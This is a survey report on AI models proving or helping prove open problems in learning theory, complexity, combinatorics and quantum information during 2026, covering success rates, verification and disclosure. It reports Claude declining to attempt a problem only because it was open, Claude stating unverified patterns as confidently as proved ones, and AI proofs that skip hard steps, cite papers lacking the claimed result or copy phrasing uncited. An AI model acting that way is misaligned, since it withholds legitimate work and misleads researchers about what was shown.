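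The wording of a prompt can also affect the result. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes a similar test on a method for solving linear equations. The prompt left unclear whether a constant could depend on the size of the matrix, and in some runs Gemini used the reading that made the problem much easier.

A follow-up paper gives an actual success rate. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, dropped the assumption that some rule is always right. If L* is the error of the best rule in the class, their learner's error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

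√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

which again matches the lower bound up to a constant. They developed the proof with GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their prompt test, 11 of 16 runs produced an essentially correct outline of the proof of the key lemma. This is better evidence than an unspecified number of attempts, but it still concerns one lemma.

### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

The best-documented answer to another COLT problem took far more prompting. The problem concerns AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one. In each round, AdaBoost picks the rule that does best on the weighted training examples, then raises the weights of those the rule got wrong and lowers the others. In small cases, the weights settle into a repeating cycle. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked in 2012 whether they always do.

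Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives a counterexample built from two small learning problems, A and B, with four and five examples. Combining them gives one problem in which AdaBoost works on A or B in bursts of five rounds. Each burst on A multiplies A's distance from a common cycle by about 0.307, and each burst on B multiplies B's distance by about 0.452. AdaBoost always turns to whichever is farther away, so the two distances stay comparable. This forces A to receive a fraction

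ln(0.452)/(ln(0.307) + ln(0.452)) ≈ 0.403

of the bursts, and with the exact factors, that fraction is irrational. If the weights approached a cycle, the pattern of bursts would eventually repeat and the fraction would be rational.

Single prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Deep Think did not solve the problem. Claude often declined to try because it recognized the question as open. Wang then used GPT-5.4 Pro to attempt proofs and Claude, in fresh conversations, to criticize them and suggest directions. In its fifth summary, Claude proposed combining two systems that approach their cycles at incompatible rates. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue this idea for a disproof, and it produced the construction.

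The saved conversations contain 133 prompts to GPT-5.4 Pro and about 64 hours of its responses. Finding the construction took about two weeks, and verifying it took more than a month. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the number of examples needed for an equal-weight start from 10³⁰ to 2,500.

A program checks the finite calculations in exact arithmetic, and a second implementation rechecks the main inequalities. Both follow the same mathematical specification, so an error in it would affect both. The rest of the argument is an ordinary written proof. Wang thanks Schapire, who helped pose the question, for feedback, but does not say that Schapire confirmed the result. It was therefore still an unconfirmed claim as of November 2026.

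GPT 5.6 Pro also helped researchers disprove a conjectured upper bound in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a paper on learners that make predictions one at a time. They had spent a long time trying to prove the bound without AI. The model then pointed them to a 1999 construction that became the basis of a counterexample.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate more of the process in *VALG*, running a system of GPT-5.6 Sol agents on nine questions from five COLT 2026 open problems. They say the agents fully solved two, one on estimating an average from single-bit messages and one on online optimization. The other seven runs produced special cases, conditional theorems or results about restricted methods. For example, one question is whether an algorithm can decompose a three-dimensional array built from r simple terms using far fewer than r² terms. The agents' theorem uses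 about r^(5/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, but assumes that the original r terms are nearly perpendicular and almost equally large. Language models reviewed the proofs and people only "roughly audited" them, so all nine results are unconfirmed.

### Sample compression

The largest claim in learning theory so far, from November 2026, concerns a question that Littlestone and Warmuth raised in 1986. A sample compression scheme keeps a few examples from a labeled sample, possibly with some extra bits, and uses them to reconstruct a rule that fits the whole sample. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, four examples are enough, because the smallest rectangle around the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest "yes" points fits the whole sample.

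Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a class with a sample compression scheme of bounded size is learnable. They asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every such class does, but the size of their scheme grows exponentially with d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, claim a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits.

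Their reconstructed rule is a weighted vote of rules from the class, and the kept examples encode both the voters and their weights:

1. For each way the class can label a set of kept points, the first matching rule in a fixed order becomes a voter. These points do not need labels.
2. The compressor repeatedly finds the example on which the current vote is most wrong and reduces the weight of the voters that erred. After O(d log d) rounds, the vote fits the whole sample. The labeled examples from these rounds are kept, so the reconstructor can repeat the calculation.

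The hard part is choosing points for the first step so that a good vote exists. The proof adds them in batches of O(d log d). Each batch increases an entropy by at least a fixed amount until a good vote exists. This entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the groups of rules that the points distinguish. The VC dimension limits it to about d times the logarithm of the number of points, so O(d log d) batches are enough. These batches contain O(d² log² d) points in total, and a final batch, if needed, adds no more than that.

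Cai and colleagues, who work at Google, say that a system of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon obtained the result autonomously, without hints and for about $344. If so, both the approach and the proof came from the model. Warmuth and Moran, two of the people best placed to judge the proof, are co-authors of the paper and therefore not independent. As of early December 2026, the result is still a claim. Even if correct, it leaves open Floyd and Warmuth's stronger conjecture that O(d) examples are enough.

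## Success rates over many problems and disclosure by authors

Most of the cases so far are successes, and successes alone cannot show how often models fail. Suppose a model can solve one open problem in a hundred, and a thousand researchers each give it a different problem. About ten get a proof and write a paper, while most of the other 990 publish nothing. Someone who reads only those ten papers sees no failures. To estimate a success rate, researchers have to choose a list of problems in advance and report the result for each.

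### Google's collection of cases

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from researchers at Google and many universities. The topics include approximation algorithms, cryptography, complexity classes, streaming algorithms (which read their data once with little memory) and online algorithms (which must make decisions before seeing the whole input). In most cases the model was an unreleased version of Gemini Deep Think that explores several lines of argument in parallel and then runs a long chain of checks on its output. OpenAI's GPT-5 collection from November 2025, the source of Bubeck's step-size test, has a wider scope, covering biology, physics and mathematics.

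In one of Google's cases, a theorem from a different field settled a conjecture about Steiner trees. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may use extra junctions. For three points at distance 1 from each other, two sides of the triangle make a network of length 2, but adding a junction in the middle reduces the length to √3, or about 1.73. The conjecture is that, among sets of points built from graphs, the set built from a star has the shortest Steiner tree. A star is a graph in which one central node is joined to all the others, and the points built from it form a regular simplex, in which every two points are the same distance apart.

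Gemini's argument starts with a map that sends the points built from any graph to the points of the simplex without increasing the distance between any two of them. The map is defined only on those points, but the Steiner tree also has junctions elsewhere. The Kirszbraun extension theorem guarantees that such a map extends to the whole space without increasing any distance. Applying the extended map to the original Steiner tree gives a network that connects the points of the simplex and is no longer than the original tree. The simplex's Steiner tree is the shortest such network, so it is also no longer than the original.

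Woodruff and colleagues found that some techniques recurred across the cases. Researchers broke problems into small lemmas, pointed out specific mistakes, or supplied an outline for the model to fill in. They also asked for counterexamples before attempting a proof. In a physics case, the model wrote and ran code to test its own formulas and used the error messages to discard wrong derivations. Woodruff and colleagues write that a model rarely solves a deep open problem in a single attempt.

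They also used the model as a reviewer. Simply asking it to review a difficult proof tended to produce superficial comments, so they used a prompt with three steps. The model wrote a first review, checked its own criticisms for errors it had invented, and then repeated the process to refine its reasoning. With this prompt, it found a fatal flaw that human reviewers had initially missed in a cryptography preprint claiming a major breakthrough on SNARGs. A SNARG is a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The preprint claimed to build one from the standard assumption that it is hard to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Its definition required a consistency property to hold always, but its construction allowed the property to fail with a tiny probability. This difference can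 matter in cryptography because an attacker may look for the rare exceptions.

The collection is presented as a set of successful collaborations, so it shows what kinds of help a model can give but not how often it gives them. The SNARG case has the same limit, because a review prompt is useful only if its false alarms are rare enough, and one correct alarm doesn't show how often false ones occur.

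### First Proof in February 2026

The First Proof test comes closer to giving a success rate because its organizers fixed the ten research questions in advance. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the solutions at the end of 13 February. They did not grade the answers or set firm rules for taking part.

Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report the results of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. They ran two versions of it with different Gemini models and pasted in the questions unchanged. A fixed prompt then told Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a journal referee, which could accept, repair or reject each proof. The team emailed the results to the organizers 52 minutes before the official solutions came out. Experts later judged them as follows:

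| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question |
| 7 | critical error | correct |
| 8 | inadequate | correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct |

The reported score of six out of ten takes the better of the two versions' answers to each problem. Neither version gave an answer to the other four problems. Separately, version A solved four problems and version B solved five. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose between answers, so someone without that expertise could not count on getting six correct answers.

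Aletheia's designers wanted it to return nothing when it had no convincing proof, because experts have little time for checking. This partly worked, since nine of the twelve proofs it submitted were acceptable, but the other three had also passed the automated referee. The referee had revised version A's proof for Problem 7, but the revised proof still relied on a rule about symmetric shapes that fails without a finiteness condition.

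In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), other researchers later used the two proofs for Problem 7 to test an AI checker. They agree that version A's proof is invalid and version B's is valid. Before testing whether the checker could find the real error in version A's proof, they cut the text down to one argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted. Without these changes, the checker was likely to report the missing assumption as the flaw.

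Google's team consulted seven mathematicians, including four specialists, about the proof for Problem 8, in symplectic geometry. Three specialists and two of the others accepted it, while the remaining two thought it lacked necessary detail. Most found parts of the proof vague, but none said it contained an error. They disagreed about whether a proof with such gaps counted as "publishable after minor revisions". The team recruited these judges itself, and some of the experts it consulted across the test were partly affiliated with Google.

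Problem 10 is close to theoretical computer science because its answer includes a bound on the amount of computation required. Two experts accepted both versions' solutions, and version A reached the best possible bound. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff reached the same bound with far less computation, using the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. They sampled several answers and combined the best parts by hand. A person who can recognize a good partial answer can therefore replace much of the automated search.

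### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch*, published on 10 June 2026, reports a stricter test. This time the organizers ran every system themselves and allowed no human input during the run. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models and gave each one 24 hours for ten new problems. One entrant was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses (programs that call public models through an interface) from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution had at least two referees.

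Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On two more, at least one system had an approach that might work but needed major repairs. On the last, a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The grading rules addressed the question that had divided the experts on Aletheia's Problem 8. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions, and passed, if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could fix the gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof also passed even if its writing and citations were poor. The score therefore measures correctness, and a passing proof may still be unfit to publish.

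The figure of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems, so it is an upper limit on what any one of them achieved. Every problem also had a known proof of at most eight pages, which rules out the hardest open questions. For both reasons, the figure does not imply a 70% chance of solving a research problem. However, screening made the set harder for models than a random sample of short research questions would have been. The contributors first tried the candidate problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The organizers dropped two candidates at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a reference that nearly answered it.

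Problem 3 is the closest in subject to learning theory. It concerns non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each weight, a separate coin is tossed that lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This fails for p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two of the coins land heads, which has probability 0.352. Milojević and Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture about sums of subsets. They suspect that proving it for every p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as that conjecture, which has been open for almost 40 years. Some of the AI systems found arguments that differed from the human solution.

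The systems did best when a problem resembled something already published. Three of them solved Problem 2, on a variant of the paper Möbius band, and all three adapted the contributor's earlier proof of a related theorem. Several solutions copied his terminology, labels and the phrasing of individual lines without citing his paper. The organizers write that they would have flagged a human submission of this kind as plagiarism. Referees also repeatedly found the imbalance that Tao describes, in which solutions work through routine steps carefully but skip hard ones, sometimes covering the gap by citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. A reader who checks a few steps at random would probably see only the careful ones.

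The organizers scheduled a third batch for August to October 2026.

### Fortnow's ratio

On the day the second batch appeared, Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who had contributed to Google's collection, gave a much lower estimate of how often AI succeeds. He wrote in the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that for every AI proof there are "hundreds of problems that we have tried to solve with AI" without visible progress.

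Fortnow does not say how he arrived at his figure of hundreds of failures per success, and nobody can check it directly because most failed attempts leave no public record. The second batch does not refute it, since all ten of those problems had known solutions. A better comparison is the run by Zhang and colleagues, whose agents reportedly solved two of nine questions from recent learning-theory open problems. If experts confirm those two proofs, Fortnow's figure is too pessimistic for newly posed questions of that kind. It could still be right for famous old problems, where people have tried the obvious approaches for decades, but no systematic trial covers those.

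Fortnow's main argument in the post was about whether P equals NP. He does not expect anyone, human or machine, to settle that question in his lifetime, because a proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm. He suggested starting with easier targets, such as proving that the satisfiability of logical formulas has no quadratic-time algorithm, but predicted that those attempts would fail too. If correct, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis claimed in October 2026 would be a far larger success than his post led readers to expect. But it is a new algorithm, so it would not answer his argument about lower bounds.

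He was also skeptical of Lean for this purpose, and said he could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof even of the trivial fact that P is closed under complement (if a fast algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question, a fast algorithm can answer its negation). Several commenters replied that formalizing complexity theory is possible in principle but takes a lot of preparation.

### A catalogue of model errors

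Few papers describe what went wrong on the way to a result, but *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) does. Between June and August 2026, Padhi used Claude to work on challenges posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. He reports five solutions and partial progress on two more problems.

Claude produced the mathematical ideas, the proofs and all the code. Padhi, whose background in mathematics was one university course in multivariable calculus, chose the problems, ran the computations, decided when to give up on an approach and insisted on checks. He thanks Zeilberger for correspondence but names no expert who checked the written proofs, so the results that depend on them are still claims as of August 2026. The computed answers are easier to trust because other people can rerun the code.

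One of the problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular chocolate bar. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The first player can always win on a bar with more than one square, but usually only one opening move wins. The challenge was to find a bar with at least three winning opening moves. Padhi reports that the 10-by-42 bar has exactly three, and a separately written program confirmed this.

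The same project contains an example of a false pattern, involving a piece of chocolate with three rows of length b followed by q rows of length 1. For each b, exactly one q makes the player to move lose. For b from 2 to 6, the values of q are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which suggests the formula 2b − 3. At b = 7 the formula predicts 11, but the correct value is 12. A second formula, for pieces with four long rows, also held for five values and failed at the sixth. According to Padhi, Claude reported patterns like these with the same confidence as identities it had verified symbolically. He therefore labeled each statement in the paper as proved, verified by machine over a stated range, or supported only by data.

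Some errors were hard to notice because they looked like mathematical results. In one program, a floating-point division filled a matrix with noise, and the solver reported that no solution existed. Padhi had lost time enlarging searches that could never succeed, so he made the solvers report the number of candidates before testing them against the data. If there were none, the search space was too small, and if there were candidates but all failed, the setup was probably wrong. In another calculation, a sign error spoiled two days of output. He found the error when he saw that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term.

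Claude also kept proposing new approaches that ran into the same obstacle in different notation. Padhi stopped this by asking what would show each proposal to be wrong and by keeping a list of ideas they had already ruled out. Claude's estimates of running time were unreliable, so he timed small cases and extrapolated.

Padhi's most useful check was to try every new tool first on a problem with a known answer. One challenge asked for a very large coefficient in a power series with five variables. The four-variable version had taken an earlier researcher 35.9 hours to compute. Claude's method reproduced that published value in under three minutes, and Padhi relied on it for the five-variable case only after this check.

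Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known value caught every error in his catalogue, and that reading through the work caught none. This is presumably due in part to his limited background, since an expert might have spotted some by reading. But Aaronson, an expert, also rejected GPT-5's early bounds by comparing them with a known protocol. The catalogue is a sample that Padhi selected, and it gives no count of attempts or errors, so it shows the kinds of failure but not their frequency.

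### What authors disclose

Theorists have begun to ask for systematic disclosure of AI use. In a proposal dated 5 August 2026, Feige (2026) wrote that work done almost entirely by AI tools and comparable in quality to papers at major theory conferences was becoming more common. Feige, who had found the error in the AlphaEvolve paper's appendix, would let researchers use any tools but require them to state how much they used AI.

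A working group on AI and theoretical computer science at the Simons Institute in Berkeley recommends a format for AI disclosure statements, with a yes or no for each of six kinds of work. Five correspond to the stages of research used in this report, and the sixth is other supporting work. Lanzinger (2026), in *FPT iff PTIME for Homomorphism Problems on Sparse-Incidence and Bounded-Independence Patterns*, answered yes for developing proofs, looking for mistakes and other supporting work, and no for the question, the approach and the writing. A "yes" for proof development could mean anything from one routine estimate to the entire proof, so most of the information is in the accompanying free-text explanation. Lanzinger writes that he usually started from a mathematical statement and a sketch, worked out the details with GPT-6 Astra until they agreed, and then wrote the proof himself.

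Lanzinger also names one specific contribution. The paper is about finding a pattern inside a larger structure, such as a set of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. One of its theorems had been proved only by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Because of the claimed refutation of that hypothesis, Lanzinger proved the theorem again under a different standard assumption, that no algorithm can find such a set of k nodes in time f(k) times a fixed power of the graph's size, for any function f.

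This new proof uses a lemma whose statement Astra proposed after seeing the general strategy. Take k points and a number M such that, for any two separate groups of points, the size of the smaller group times the distance between the groups is at most M. The lemma states that some point then has a total distance to all the others of at most a constant times M log k. In other words, if no two large groups are far apart, some central point has a small total distance to the others. The first proof of the lemma relied on an advanced theorem about representing distances, but the paper now has a more elementary proof that is easier to verify.

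Astra also formalized the paper's main theorem in Lean. The declaration lists what the formalization covers, and the lemma Astra proposed is not on the list. A reader who saw only "verified in Lean" could easily assume the lemma was included. Authors using the Simons format are not asked to say who checked each part or which attempts failed.

Tian and Narayanan make recommendations that would fill the first of these gaps. They ask authors to disclose the use of AI at each stage of research, and to report separately who checked the reasoning and how they certified any numerical computation. They also want papers to put more emphasis on explaining the ideas, because a result may be reproducible even if nobody understands it. They advise against stating what percentage of a result came from AI, since measuring by time spent, lines of text or importance would give different numbers.

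Tian and Narayanan's survey of 24 results in information theory shows how much current disclosures leave out. People posed the question in every case. In 11 cases, the public description is too vague to tell whether the authors used a single prompt, a long conversation or an automated system. In nine, it does not establish who, if anyone, checked the complete reasoning. Seven results have a reported Lean verification and six a check by the authors. An independent expert may have checked only one result, and the disclosure for that one is ambiguous. Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations, so these counts do not describe the whole field.

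The Courtade–Kumar conjecture shows why these details matter. Suppose a channel flips each bit of a random string with the same probability. The conjecture states that no yes-or-no function of the original bits shares more information with the received string than a single original bit does. Google's February collection contained partial results on it. By early November 2026, Tian and Narayanan had listed four separate proofs, all involving AI. An internal OpenAI model produced one, and Woodruff co-authored another. Three of the four have reported Lean verifications.

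Ky and Tran, who wrote the fourth proof, accept responsibility for it but do not explicitly say that they checked the whole argument, so Tian and Narayanan leave its grade open. The Lean proofs support the conjecture but not the steps of Ky and Tran's argument, so anyone who wants to reuse those steps still has to verify them.

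## Quantum proofs from the summer and autumn of 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published proofs for ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an internal version of its then unreleased model Astra. Lijie Chen announced the proofs, according to Aaronson's blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists new bounds on sphere packing and error-correcting codes, and two results in group theory. The results in theoretical computer science include a theorem about quantum games, a lower bound for arithmetic circuits that compute the permanent, and a hardness of approximation result for the Closest Vector Problem.

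SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the announcement came with 249 pages of manuscripts, model-written walkthroughs of the reasoning, and Lean files for all ten results. The files contain no `sorry`, so no step is missing. Willison (2026) interprets OpenAI's cost figure as less than $2,000 per problem, and notes that the company did not say how many other problems it spent that much on without solving them. The batch's success rate is therefore unknown, as it is for Google's collection.

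### Quantum parallel repetition

The theorem about quantum games concerns two players, Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. A referee draws a pair of questions from a known distribution, sends one to each player, and decides from their answers whether they win. The value of the game is the highest winning probability that any strategy achieves. In an entangled game, the players may share a quantum state before the questions arrive. Measuring this state can correlate their answers in ways that no advance agreement could, but does not let them send messages.

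In the n-fold parallel repetition of a game, each player receives n independent questions at once, and the pair must win all n copies. Players who treat the copies separately win with probability vⁿ, where v is the value of one copy. Players can sometimes do better by letting each answer depend on all n questions.

Uriel Feige found a game for players without entanglement in which winning two copies at once is no harder than winning one. The referee tosses two coins and shows one to Alice and the other to Bob. Each must name a player and a coin result. They win if they both name the same player and the result that player saw. One of them always has to guess what the other saw, so the value is 1/2.

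In two copies of the game, Alice sees a₁ and a₂, and Bob sees b₁ and b₂. They agree to name Alice in the first copy and Bob in the second. Alice knows a₁ and guesses that b₂ equals it, while Bob knows b₂ and guesses that a₁ equals it. Either both guesses are right or both are wrong, so the players win both copies with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

Repetition is a basic way to make interactive proofs with several provers more reliable, so theorists wanted to know how fast the value must fall as the number of copies grows. Ran Raz proved that it falls exponentially for every game without entanglement. For entangled players, *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) reports that several groups had proved exponential decay for special types of games, such as those in which the two players' questions are independent. The best result for general games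 was a 2016 theorem by Henry Yuen, which gives only polynomial decay. A polynomial bound such as 1/n halves only when the number of copies doubles, whereas an exponential bound halves each time the referee adds a fixed number of copies.

OpenAI's theorem gives exponential decay for every two-player entangled game. The rate depends on ε¹³, where ε = 1 − v and v is the game's value. For a game with value 0.9, the bound starts to fall noticeably only after roughly 10¹³ copies, ignoring all other factors. Song has since reduced the exponent from 13 to 3, which lowers that number to about a thousand and matches the exponent in Holenstein's version of Raz's theorem.

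### Yuen's account of the proof

Proofs in Raz's tradition work by contradiction. If the players won all n copies of the game too often, then, once they had won some of the copies, they would win another with probability above the game's value v. Two players in a single game could then put their own questions into that copy, simulate the rest, and win more often than the value allows.

The simulation is difficult because the players must start from the quantum state they would share after those earlier wins. This state depends on both of their questions, and each player knows only one. Uhlmann's theorem can help here. If two joint states look nearly the same from Bob's side, Alice can turn one into something close to the other by acting on her side alone.

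Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his own paper stopped. The new idea is a particular purification, a description of an uncertain quantum state as part of a larger, fully known state. The model built this purification from a resolvent, a matrix inverse of the same kind as the (I − E)⁻¹ in the QMA proof. Calculations with matrix entropies show that the choice works, and an Uhlmann transformation then aligns the players' states. Yuen thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know the techniques collectively, though he had not yet found anyone who recognized the calculations.

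He wrote this on 2 August, a day after the announcement, and said he did not understand the proof yet but presumed it was correct because of the Lean formalization. The problem had been one of his favorites since graduate school, and about a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much progress. That is one person's attempt, and OpenAI has not published how long its internal model worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far apart the two models are.

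The manuscript disappointed Yuen. It covers standard setup at length but introduces the crux, the Uhlmann transformation, without comment in Section 4. He writes that a human paper organized like this would make him suspect the writers had something to hide. The model's own walkthrough did not help much either, since it goes straight from the problem statement to the resolvent. Yuen expected to need perhaps an afternoon to check the calculations, but he lacked a reason to try this approach and some idea of what else it could prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT about this and ended up frustrated. He wrote that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding."

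By October, specialists were treating exponential decay as proved and working on the rate. This is good evidence that the theorem is right, although it does not answer Yuen's questions about why the proof works.

### Shadow tomography

In July 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's batch, four specialists published a result on shadow tomography that came from a released model. Their explanation was much more careful than OpenAI's. Shadow tomography uses copies of an unknown quantum state to estimate, to within ε, the probability of "yes" for each of m yes-or-no measurements.

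With ordinary data, about (log m)/ε² samples are enough to answer m questions to within error ε, because the same samples can be reused for every question. Measuring a quantum state can damage it, so the simplest method uses fresh copies of the state for each question and needs about m times as many. Aaronson asked in 2016 how few copies are enough.

One family of methods keeps a running guess of the state and searches for a measurement on which the guess is off by more than ε. Each such measurement improves the guess. For a state of dimension d (2^q for q qubits), about (log d)/ε² improvements are enough, and each search takes about (log m)²/ε² copies. The total is about (log m)²(log d)/ε⁴ copies, which is the bound Bădescu and O'Donnell had reached, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

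In *Online Shadow Tomography Matching the Classical Bounds* (2026), Chen, O'Donnell, Pelecanos and Wright reduced this to (log m)√(log d)/ε³ with an online method, which can answer each question before seeing the next. They also proved a bound of √m/ε², which does not depend on the dimension and is better when there are few measurements. The lower bound is (log m)/ε², as for ordinary data.

Two papers followed within three months. *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography* (2026) removed the dimension from the bound while keeping the dependence on m to powers of log m. Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, then reached (log m)·log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the probability of failure. They first solve an easier problem, where the state comes from a known distribution. A theorem from game theory then implies that some measurement works equally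 well for every state, but it gives no way to construct one. Apart from the term for δ, the bound for the quantum problem is now larger than the bound for the ordinary one by a single factor of log m, and Grewal and colleagues explain why their approach cannot easily remove that factor.

The table compares the bounds for a million measurements on 50 qubits, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. It sets all constants to 1 and ignores smaller logarithmic factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

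| Bound | Formula | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies for each measurement | m(log m)/ε² | 1.4 billion |
| Bădescu and O'Donnell | (log m)²(log d)/ε⁴ | 66 million |
| July 2026 | (log m)√(log d)/ε³ | 81,000 |
| October 2026 | (log m)·log(m/δ)/ε² | 25,000 |
| Lower bound | (log m)/ε² | 1,400 |

The July paper has an unusually clear statement on AI use. ChatGPT 5.6-Sol Pro generated the main ideas, including the central proof strategies. The four researchers studied, refined and verified them, then substantially rewrote the presentation and added motivation. Readers should not have Yuen's difficulty with this paper, because the researchers had to understand the argument before explaining it. In Tian and Narayanan's terms, the proof has been checked by its authors. The later papers cite the result as the previous record, which shows that the field accepts it but is not a separate check.

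### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The third result is about whether quantum computers can have a large advantage on inputs without any special pattern. Theorists study this by counting queries, the times an algorithm looks at its input. Shor's factoring algorithm includes a method that finds the period of a sequence with exponentially fewer queries than any classical method. But the method relies on a promise that the sequence is periodic, which is true of only a tiny fraction of all sequences.

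A folklore conjecture holds that some such promise is always necessary. Under this conjecture, a classical algorithm can estimate the acceptance probability of any quantum algorithm that makes T queries to a string of bits. The estimate is accurate to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, and the number of classical queries is polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this to a question about polynomials. The acceptance probability of a T-query quantum algorithm is a polynomial p of degree at most 2T in the input bits, for the same reason that degrees stay low in the QMA proof. Its value on every input is between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i is the average of (p(X) − p(Xⁱ))² over random inputs X, where Xⁱ is X with bit i flipped. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture states that if p has degree d and variance v, some bit has influence at least (v/d)^C for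 a fixed constant C.

Both conditions on p matter:

- The sum of n bits divided by √n has degree 1 and variance 1/4, but every influence is only 1/n. The conjecture excludes it because its values go up to √n.
- The majority vote of n bits (for odd n) only takes the values 0 and 1 and also has variance 1/4, but every influence is at most 1/√n. Here the degree grows with n.

The best earlier bound for general polynomials, which follows from work by Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell, was exponentially small in d. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the full conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he had not yet studied the 19-page paper carefully but found it "very approachable and clear". Keller and Klein later withdrew the paper.

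On 6 November 2026, David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) posted a proof that an AI system had produced. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) shows that if a polynomial of degree d and variance v takes values between 0 and 1 on all bit strings, some bit has influence at least (v/d)⁷. The more exact bound is a constant times v^(5/2)/d⁶. The best powers are unknown, but the power of v cannot go below 2, because the average of n bits has variance 1/(4n) and each bit has influence 1/n².

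### What it means for quantum speed-ups

The theorem gives a simple classical algorithm, which queries the most influential bit, substitutes the answer into p, and repeats until the variance is small. The average of the remaining polynomial is then a good estimate of p on most inputs. The influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start. Querying a bit removes its influence from the total and leaves the others unchanged on average. While the variance is large, each query therefore reduces the total by at least a certain amount on average, which limits the number of queries needed.

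Turturean calculates that (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries are enough. With T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10³⁴, too many for the guarantee to be of practical use. The bound matters because it is polynomial, which rules out exponential quantum speed-ups on most inputs.

This result does not affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs are guaranteed to have a particular structure, or polynomial speed-ups such as Grover's quadratic speed-up for searching a list. It also applies only to decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the corresponding statement for search problems is false, because Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem with an exponential quantum speed-up on random inputs.

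The theorem also affects the question of whether quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones when both can consult an oracle with random answers. Blanc and colleagues explain that a proof that they are, even for classical algorithms that only have to succeed on most inputs, would now imply that quantum computers are more powerful without an oracle too. Nobody knows how to prove that, so the question about random oracles is probably just as hard.

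### How the proof works

The proof gives every input x a list of non-negative weights, one for each bit. For any other input y, the weights of the bits on which x and y differ must add up to at least |p(x) − p(y)|. Turturean calls such a list a row, and Blanc and colleagues call it a fractional certificate. For the average of n bits, a weight of 1/n on each bit is enough, for a total of 1. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved that a bounded polynomial of degree d has a certificate at every input with total weight at most proportional to d². The exposition by Blanc and colleagues uses the degree only through this result.

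The next step turns p into a function f that takes only the values 0 and 1, by choosing a threshold t and setting f(x) = 1 when p(x) > t. Dividing the weights at x by |p(x) − t| gives a certificate for f. Inputs with p(x) close to t get very expensive certificates. The central inequality allows for this by averaging the reciprocals of the costs:

max Inf_i(f) ≥ 4 · E[1/cost(x), where f(x) = 1] · E[1/cost(x), where f(x) = 0].

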